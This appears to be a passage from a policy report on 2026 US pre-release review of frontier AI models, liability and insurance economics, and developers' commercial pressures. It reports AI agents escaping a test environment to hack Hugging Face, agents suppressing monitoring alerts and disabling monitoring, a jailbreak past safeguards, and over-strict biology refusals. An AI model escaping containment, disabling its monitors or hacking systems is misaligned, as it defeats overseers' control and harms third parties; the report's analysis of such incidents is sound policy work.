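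Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5, at first only for partners whose names remain secret. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

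The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter itself covered nearly every foreigner and didn't name any military use. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

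Even if Commerce may control the models as a technology, it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting them. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

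The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access gives away that ability as well as a service. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because export rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude finished software, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. That comparison may understate the problem. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories already extract capabilities from its models this way. But the letter restricted every foreigner, including those who asked only a handful of questions.

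The government had other options, each with its own difficulty:

- Congress could have passed a law requiring approval before release, but it had not.
- The Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, might have let the government compel companies to hand over models. The government did not invoke it.
- Commerce could have put the models on its list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.
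- The Treasury can restrict some cloud services through sanctions, but the law behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech challenged the directive in a lawsuit on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle whether access to a model is an export.

### How a voluntary review became something like a licence

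OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6, then agreed to their request for a limited launch on 26 June and told them who the first partners were. It waited until 8 July for clearance to launch more widely. None of this contradicted the disclaimer in Trump's order, because no official had ordered OpenAI to do anything.

OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that the government considered a danger. For the hypothetical $80 billion developer, waiting twelve days for approval would cost about $260 million in sales of the new model. If it refused and the government shut down models that bring in half its revenue for nineteen days, it would lose about $2.1 billion. It should wait if it thinks refusing carries more than a one-in-eight chance of a shutdown. The government need not threaten the developer or be sure of winning in court, because the developer would lose the money long before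 a judge ruled.

The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the steps together amount to one. A law firm had already warned on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, that participation might prove nearly mandatory because companies that stayed out risked national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

Fear of misuse was only part of the reason for government review. OpenAI had itself proposed a network of government-approved partners, and one of its executives said the company would press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. Large developers may also gain from rules that smaller competitors have never seen, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Still, Altman called the limited launch "bad news", which suggests OpenAI liked the idea of government review more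 than the delay.

The best evidence that approval became routine is a list of records that the government refused to release to Protect Democracy. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the list, which the government provided on 30 October. It includes 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, and the latest is dated 17 September, so officials kept approving developers' early customers for months after GPT-5.6 was released.

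The public record of the government delaying or withdrawing models is much more limited, consisting mainly of the Anthropic shutdown and the GPT-5.6 delay, both in June. The Center for American Progress says that experts across the political spectrum use the term "de facto licensing". A later article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), also uses the term, but Adam Conner wrote both articles, so they are not independent. A normal licensing system also has published criteria and a way to appeal, which companies did not get.

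### The secret framework

Officials finished the framework for these reviews at the end of July. On 4 August they went through it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House declined to publish the framework.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported leaked details of the review, which covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. The models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who used them. Several groups of officials would take part, and no single office would be in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

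Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30 days. It is unclear whether these are the developer's own employees. If they are, the review could reduce the American lead as well as sales.

The framework leaves out open models, which is a sizeable gap because nobody can recall a dangerous one after its release. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open models lagged six to ten months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and it later measured a shorter lag. It cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps as quickly. If they do catch up that quickly, a 30-day review of closed models gives defenders some time to prepare but doesn't keep the capability from criminals for long. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the White House was considering extending the framework to open models.

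The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, as the AI critic Gary Marcus described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but at the end of October it withheld every other record it had found, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The withheld records include the seven-page framework.

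Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework. The government identified one record, a draft executive order from 24 May, and withheld it too. The public therefore cannot tell whether government lawyers found a legal basis for the reviews or concluded that a voluntary scheme did not need one.

### What British tests found in December

By the end of 2026 officials had better evidence for their fears than in June. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest test so far. Zero Energy is a simulated corporate network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route planted by its designers for models to find, so a model had to discover its own way through the network.

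OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation the government had held back in June, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

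The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, so it would probably succeed at least 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Those conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would face the safeguards, and a well-run company would have people watching for intruders.

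However, the results are more worrying for a regulator than these caveats suggest. Safeguards can fail, as Amazon's report about Anthropic's model apparently showed, and a thief who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards. Many small organisations also have nobody watching their networks at night. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

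### Was the government right to act this way?

The best argument for the government's position is how quickly models are improving. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and by December newer models were beating a much harder test on every attempt. If the length of hacking task that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow more than thirtyfold in the two years that Congress might need to pass a law. Even critics accept that the government needs some power to intervene. The Center for American Progress grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), calls review before release reasonable in principle. For decades, governments have reviewed technologies that have both civilian and military uses.

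Some secrecy makes sense too. A developer that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just under the threshold, and an attacker could learn from it which weaknesses worry the government most. Officials also say that the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists. A public list might show thieves where to look for a powerful unreleased model.

But these reasons don't justify hiding the rules of the process. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". There is a precedent in export controls, where, De Mooy notes, the government for decades published the strength of encryption that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. The British institute's December report also gave the public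 the results and their limits, while the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments.

Because the criteria are secret, a developer cannot tell before training whether the government will want to review a model, or what changes would satisfy the reviewers. De Mooy adds that nobody has said what happens after 30 days if officials are still worried. She wants the model to go ahead unless the government names a legal power to stop it. She also wants written reasons and an appeal to another authority, since a company can't easily challenge an unexplained decision.

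Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or delaying one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that either has happened. However, the administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the administration's actions in that dispute "illegal and baseless". This history makes decisions about Anthropic's models harder to trust when officials won't explain them.

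### How feasible is the scheme?

The government's scheme does better on enforcement than on the other three tests of feasibility. The Commerce Department removed two leading models from worldwide use within hours, without inspectors or a trial. This was possible because American companies run these models on their own servers and can switch off access. The same method would not work for models whose weights people have already downloaded. It is also blunt, since hospitals, banks and other customers with no part in the dispute lost a service without warning.

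Reviewers get some of the information they need by testing a model directly, and officials have a measure for the cyber risk they care about. But a review of nearly finished models comes too late to prevent earlier accidents inside the company. The Congressional Research Service warns that 30 days may be too short to find every risk, and that developers can decline to take part. It also notes that storing sensitive details about many models in government systems could attract attackers.

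The scheme has broad but fragile political support. Leading developers accept it, security officials get early access, and Trump can tell voters that he has imposed no licensing. Stan describes opposition from a coalition of left and right, mostly to the secrecy rather than the testing. But the support depends on one president, and in September Trump was publicly dismissing calls for guardrails.

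The scheme's greatest weakness is its legal authority. Just Security expects that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no statute behind it. The voluntary scheme avoids that problem for now, because when a developer agrees to wait, there is no government order for a judge to strike down. If a developer refused, the government would have to fall back on export controls and might lose in court. Some bills in Congress would give the reviews a legal basis, but until one passes, the scheme depends on developers accepting a short delay to avoid a long lawsuit.

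## Who pays for an irreversible AI accident?

If a frontier model caused a disaster costing trillions of dollars, the public would bear most of the loss, because no developer has enough money to pay for it. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, although it works better for accidents they could afford. Governments could require precautions, but they have their own reasons to neglect unlikely disasters. California sued OpenAI in response to the near-misses of 2026, but Congress did not pass a law.

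### Lawsuits or rules

A government can make a dangerous activity safer by letting victims sue after an accident or by requiring precautions beforehand. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability is appropriate for ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules.

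Developers know far more than officials about their own models. This favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes can take precautions that an official would never think of. But liability also depends on victims knowing what happened to them. A pedestrian can usually identify the car that hit him, but a hospital that loses its records overnight may not know that an AI agent deleted them, let alone whose agent it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) suggests that regulation or taxes may work better when the state has to make an effort to discover harmful conduct.

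A company can escape a lawsuit when victims can't identify it as the one that harmed them. In principle, courts can correct for this by raising damages. If victims can identify the company only half the time, doubling the damages restores its incentive to take care. This stops working once the damages exceed what the company can pay.

Liability is often cheaper to run than regulation, because nobody pays for a lawsuit until harm occurs, while a regulator needs staff every year. But Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost at least a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. Frontier AI also has few developers to supervise, so a regulator would cost little compared with a trillion-dollar loss.

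For irreversible accidents, the ability to pay matters most. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. He can lose only $30,000, so he takes no more care than if the harm were $30,000. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Companies can be judgment-proof too. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant even if society would be better off without it, and then spend too little on running it safely.

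### A precaution that a developer would refuse

In Shavell's model, a company spends x on safety, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. If an accident would cause harm h, the best level of spending for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of safety plus the expected harm. A company worth y, where y is less than h, roughly minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore stops spending too soon, when another dollar on safety would save it only a dollar of expected losses but would still prevent more than a dollar of expected harm.

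To apply this model to the earlier hypothetical safety measure, suppose it costs $5 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 trillion disaster from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The measure is worth $20 billion a year to society but only $1.75 billion a year to a company valued at $1.75 trillion, so the company declines it and society loses a net benefit of $15 billion a year. The company would accept only precautions that prevented more than $11 of expected harm for every dollar it spent.

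This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Courts more often apply a negligence rule, under which it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that being judgment-proof matters less under negligence, because a company that takes enough care is not liable. In the example, a company without the precaution has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of losing $1.75 trillion, an expected loss of $3.5 billion. If the precaution removed that liability, the company would pay up to $3.5 billion for it. It would still refuse a $5 billion precaution, but it would accept one at $3 billion, which it would refuse under strict liability.

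A negligence rule has problems of its own. It loses its advantage if the disaster would ruin even a careful company. Judges must also decide how much care is enough, which is hard when AI researchers disagree. A company that meets the standard doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to limit the dangerous activity itself. Shavell gives research and development as an example of something courts would struggle to include in a standard of care. Training a more capable model is research and development, so a negligence rule might make developers train models more carefully without making them consider whether to train them at all.

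Shavell lists several remedies for injurers who cannot pay. A government could require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but no company could hold $20 trillion. It could make whoever controls the company liable as well, or prosecute executives. It could also tax the expected harm in advance, which doesn't require the company to be able to pay for the disaster. In the example, the tax would be $40 billion a year without the precaution and $20 billion with it, so the company would spend $5 billion on the precaution to save $20 billion in tax.

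Nobody knows the probabilities needed to set such a tax accurately. If officials thought the risk was a tenth of its true size, the precaution would save the company only $2 billion in tax, and the company would refuse it. Even an accurate tax of $20 billion would take a quarter of the revenue of a developer with $80 billion in annual revenue. Officials could require the precaution with less exact knowledge. The precaution would be worth its cost as long as it cut the yearly chance of an accident by at least 0.025 percentage points, a quarter of the reduction assumed above.

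### Could the largest developers pay?

Many possible accidents would cost far less than $20 trillion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so he thought it extremely unlikely that any of them would be unable to pay, but plausible that smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would be. He was less sure about OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, and Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion. They might be able to raise the money from investors, unless the accident had scared investors off.

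The result surprised Trout, who had argued that inability to pay was the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if a law made them keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

This is consistent with the example above because $20 billion is a thousandth of $20 trillion. If a precaution cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth $20 million both to society and to a company that could pay the damages. The largest developers are judgment-proof only for accidents much bigger than those Trout tested.

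Trout gives other reasons why developers may take too little care to prevent accidents they can pay for. Safety research costs a lot at the start and helps competitors who didn't pay for it. Start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and the company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. A developer that seems vital to the economy or national security may also expect the government to rescue it.

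Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators realised that they were "hostages of each other", since one company's mistake could turn the public against them all. They set up a body to inspect one another's plants. A serious AI accident could similarly turn the public against all AI developers, but each would still prefer its competitors to do most of the work of preventing one.

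Developers lose customers over some mistakes even without legal penalties. A developer whose chatbot invents facts less often than its rivals' will sell more, so Trout sees less need for intervention on such errors. He expects developers to be most neglectful of rare accidents that hurt people who are not their customers.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 risks over three rounds and could change their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. The study defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. They gave the highest figure, 21.5 per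 cent, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, a category that covers misuse as well as accidents. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with pragmatic safeguards.

These numbers are opinions, and they look high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. The categories overlap, so the combined figure would be lower, but still alarming.

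The definition of a catastrophe also covers very different events. A company worth $1.75 trillion could probably pay for a $100 billion loss, so liability could still deter it if victims could prove who was responsible. The same company could not pay for a million deaths, because even at $2 million per death the damages would be $2 trillion.

### When insurers make their clients safer

Insurance can make a developer pay for the risk of a future accident now. If safer companies pay lower premiums, a developer saves money by taking care, even if the accident never happens. But companies that could not pay for a disaster have little reason to buy enough cover. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 would have to buy $100,000 of cover, and 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne himself. A government that wants developers to carry enough insurance would probably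 have to require it.

Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for the accident. Shavell finds that this depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can easily check whether a factory has sprinklers and charge less if it does. It may struggle to tell how well a nuclear operator trains its staff, and then full cover weakens the operator's reason to train them properly. Similarly, an insurer could check whether a frontier AI developer isolates its test computers from the internet, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer's researchers take a worrying test result seriously.

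Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, collects evidence from other industries on how insurance affects safety. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to make companies more careless, while insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to make them safer. One American study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer. Insurers try hardest to prevent accidents when they have a few large clients and a single accident could cost them a very large sum. They also do better when they specialise, or when their clients own the insurer and so share the savings from fewer accidents.

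The nuclear industry shows both the promise and the limits of relying on insurers to improve safety. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. But nuclear operators already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened. They created an insurer of their own, and required its clients to join the body that inspects plants, only after the accident.

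Insurers can even make matters worse, because they want to pay out less, and helping a client hide evidence of negligence may be cheaper than helping it prevent harm. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court. Insurers also have more trouble with deliberate attacks than with accidents, so they would do less to stop hackers or terrorists from misusing a model.

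Without new laws, the insurance market is unlikely to do much about AI disasters. Existing policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure, for example. Insurers told Trout that they might offer AI developers a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. He expects they would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million.

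Trout would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover and could not insure itself through a subsidiary, as large technology companies often do. He would encourage developers to form a jointly owned insurer and, if they failed to, force insurance companies to jointly cover them. At an annual premium of 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million, which the largest developers could easily afford.

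But $2 billion is a ten-thousandth of the cost of the disaster in the example. Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against human extinction, but argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also make the worst ones less likely when they have similar causes. This is plausible for an agent that escapes from a test environment, since better isolation would stop both a costly break-in and something worse. It is less convincing for a failure that appears only in systems much more capable than those the insurer has seen. An insurance requirement could therefore supplement safety rules but not replace them.

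### Do governments have better reasons to act?

The experts in the Delphi study assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers and to governance bodies, including governments and regulators. They judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. People usually expect governments to do better than companies because governments answer to those groups in a way that companies do not.

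The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok disputes this in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). He argues that most of the harm from an existential disaster would fall outside any one country's borders and after its current leaders have left office, so leaders will mostly ignore it. He points to public debt and climate change, where governments have pushed huge costs onto future generations. He says governments also want powerful AI for their armies, and that they restricted civilian nuclear power while racing one another to build nuclear bombs.

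Tabarrok adds that even successful campaigns for regulation can go wrong. The environmental movement won strong laws in the 1970s, including the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires reviews of many construction projects. He says oil and gas projects later gained exemptions that solar and wind farms did not, so the law now slows the move away from fossil fuels. He sees a similar danger in AI. When Sam Altman testified to the US Senate in 2023, senators asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his warning about a threat to human existence and suggested Altman might have meant jobs.

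The illustrative example supports part of this argument. Over a four-year term, the precaution would cut the chance of disaster from about 0.8 per cent to 0.4 per cent. With or without it, a president would have a better than 99 per cent chance of leaving office before a disaster happened, so a president who required it would almost certainly annoy a powerful industry for no visible benefit. A government that ignored losses abroad would also undervalue the precaution. If a quarter of the $20 trillion loss fell at home, the precaution would be worth $5 billion a year to that government, which is exactly what it costs and still almost three times what it is worth to the company.

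One reader of the post asked why anyone would then trust companies, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that companies handle costs over time better than politicians do. A farmer about to retire won't ruin his soil, because he would get less for the farm, but a retiring politician cannot sell his office and so has less reason to protect its future value. This is a good point about damage that a company can survive. But a share price cannot fall below zero, so shareholders have no more reason to fear a $20 trillion disaster than one that merely bankrupts the company. The reader also objected that democracy would be pointless if politicians cared only about themselves, and that voters can elect people who look beyond the next election.

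Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation already know how often it fails and think that leaving AI unregulated would be worse. He wanted targeted rules, starting with one requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do. The AI researcher Richard Ngo was more worried about strong regulation, which he thought might lead to totalitarian government or put AI in the hands of officials who are worse than companies at making it safe. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, answered that advanced AI itself makes totalitarianism more likely. He supported a pause partly to allow time to deal with that danger.

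Tabarrok shows that governments have poor incentives, but not that they would do worse than companies left alone. A rule can improve matters even if officials support it for selfish reasons, such as fear of blame. His objection is strongest against a permit system that lobbyists can fill with exemptions and weakest against a simple duty to disclose. His claim that no government would consider regulating AI systems that act against human interests is now partly out of date. By late 2026 California was suing OpenAI over agents that had escaped the company's control, although the federal reviews of new models still focused on hacking.

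### What the near-misses changed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The attack followed the June breach of the statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Both incidents were far less harmful than the disaster in the example.

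California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and sued it on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change those practices and give up any profits from them.

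A lawsuit of this kind avoids some of the weaknesses that Shavell identified. Victims of a near-miss may lose too little to make suing worthwhile, even when a lawsuit would lead the company to prevent something much worse. An attorney general can sue on behalf of the public without waiting for a large loss. A court order to change dangerous practices also takes effect before a disaster, so it doesn't depend on whether the company could pay for the damage. But the judge would have to decide how a frontier developer should contain its agents, which is close to a regulator's job.

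The state also says it had trouble getting information from OpenAI. According to the complaint, as described in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It then allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the allegations are true, even a state with subpoena powers could not easily find out what had happened inside the company, which is an argument for requiring in advance that companies report incidents.

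The incidents led OpenAI to change some of its practices. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. In September several AI executives, including Altman, called for slower development. But in October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, so the new measures had not solved the problem.

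Based on Shavell's model, near-misses may change a developer's behaviour only partly, because they can raise its estimate of the risk of a disaster but not the amount it can lose. If the developer in the example doubled its estimate of the yearly risk to 0.4 per cent, and the precaution would still halve that risk, the precaution would be worth $3.5 billion to the company, less than the $5 billion it costs. The company would have to roughly triple its original estimate before it took the precaution.

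The federal government reacted less than California did. In September Trump dismissed calls for new guardrails, although his administration agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. Politicians may have found the Hugging Face break-in easy to ignore because the victim was another AI company and few voters had lost anything.

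## How do profit and speed shape what developers do about safety?

A late release is expensive for frontier developers, which have huge computing bills. Safety benefits them too, because some customers, recruits and politicians care about it, but that benefit is much less certain. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back, and each delay probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet one forecast suggests that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

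### Bills that fall due whatever happens

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. The accounts it published before joining the stock market in November also show how much it has committed to pay suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $447.5 billion is due through 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year, and nearly all the rest from 2031 to 2045. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, or $1.34 billion a week, slightly more than the $1.3 billion a week that customers were paying it.

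Some of these contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes a minimum sum even if it doesn't use the computers. About a quarter of the total is more flexible, because Anthropic can end those arrangements or they start only if certain conditions are met. Anthropic is also in no danger of running out of money soon, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its stock market listing raised more. But its commitments are sized for a much larger company than it is today.

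Renting computing capacity on short-term contracts would make it easier for a developer to slow down, but it costs more. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blamed short-term computing, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. A developer can therefore cut its costs by signing long contracts, but that makes a pause more expensive.

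OpenAI has disclosed less. By Parekh's estimates from November, it takes in about $1.35 billion a week, and its computing commitments put it under similar pressure.

Investors expect growth as well. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the third-quarter rate. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), so shareholders presumably now expect even more growth. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes how analysts might consider Anthropic "slow and too safe" if OpenAI released a better chatbot first, even if Anthropic had good reasons to wait.

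Shareholders cannot easily replace Anthropic's leaders, though. As a public benefit corporation, the company has a legal duty to balance profit against the interests of people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and that the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements allow the company to give up profit for safety but don't oblige it to do so in any given case. Investors can still sell their shares, which would lower the value of employees' stock and make it harder for the company to raise money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose.

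Models also go out of date quickly. Anthropic attributes its growth to new models and products, and in the first nine months of 2026 it earned 79 per cent of its revenue from customers who pay for what they use. Many of them could presumably move work to a competitor without waiting for a subscription to end. Revenue growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks one cause was that customers liked OpenAI's models better. Price cuts and discounts also reduced the quarter's growth in revenue by about $600 million. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it can use its own models to speed up its research. If he is right, finishing a model late delays work on the next model as well as sales.

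### What does a week's delay cost?

A developer that delays a new model keeps selling the old one, so it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. At $17 billion a quarter, revenue is $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, the assumption used earlier for the 30-day government review, a week's delay costs $130 million.

Growth can make the loss from a delay larger. Revenue that rises 47 per cent in a quarter rises about 3 per cent a week. If a week's delay pushed all later growth back by a week, a quarter that would have brought in $17 billion would bring in about $500 million less, and later quarters would fall short too. That assumption is pessimistic, because some growth comes from customers who are still discovering what existing models can do.

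None of the three figures separates sales that are postponed from sales that are lost for years. A customer who wants the new model may buy it a week later, but a company that has rebuilt its software around a competitor's model may not switch back. The figures also count revenue, not profit, although a developer with take-or-pay contracts saves little on computing when it sells less. They also leave out what the developer gains from the extra week, such as finding a flaw before release or avoiding a lawsuit.

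A manager will see the $130 million in the next quarterly report, but an avoided accident won't show up in any report.

### When safety pays

Business customers will pay for safety that protects them, but other safeguards can drive customers away. For example, strict safeguards against biological misuse can frustrate biologists whose harmless questions get refused. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei said in October that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict safeguards in this area as a selling point for their own models.

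Limits on what customers may do can also be expensive. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors in the filing that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. Anthropic also warned there that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the largest share offering on record still went ahead.

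Recruitment may be a stronger force, because few people know how to train frontier models and they can choose where to work. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". A developer that takes safety seriously can attract and keep people with these concerns. But they also want to work with the best models, and signing a statement is much easier than leaving a well-paid job.

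Reputation and fear of harsher laws matter more after a scandal. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a voter backlash against AI in the November midterm elections. The Democrats won the House of Representatives, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. Developers now have more reason to show that they can behave well without being forced to. However, a careful developer's competitors also benefit from any goodwill it earns in Congress, without having to take the same care.

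### The "race to the top"

Amodei believes that one careful company can use these forces to improve behaviour across the industry, which he calls a "race to the top". Other developers can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices also attract talented staff, and competitors adopt the practices to avoid losing those people. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

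This is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a method for testing models. It is less plausible for a six-month delay, because a competitor may gain more by taking Anthropic's customers than it loses in recruits. The evidence also comes from the head of the company that the theory justifies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is favorable to the idea but notes that applicants want to fit in at Anthropic, so they may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision.

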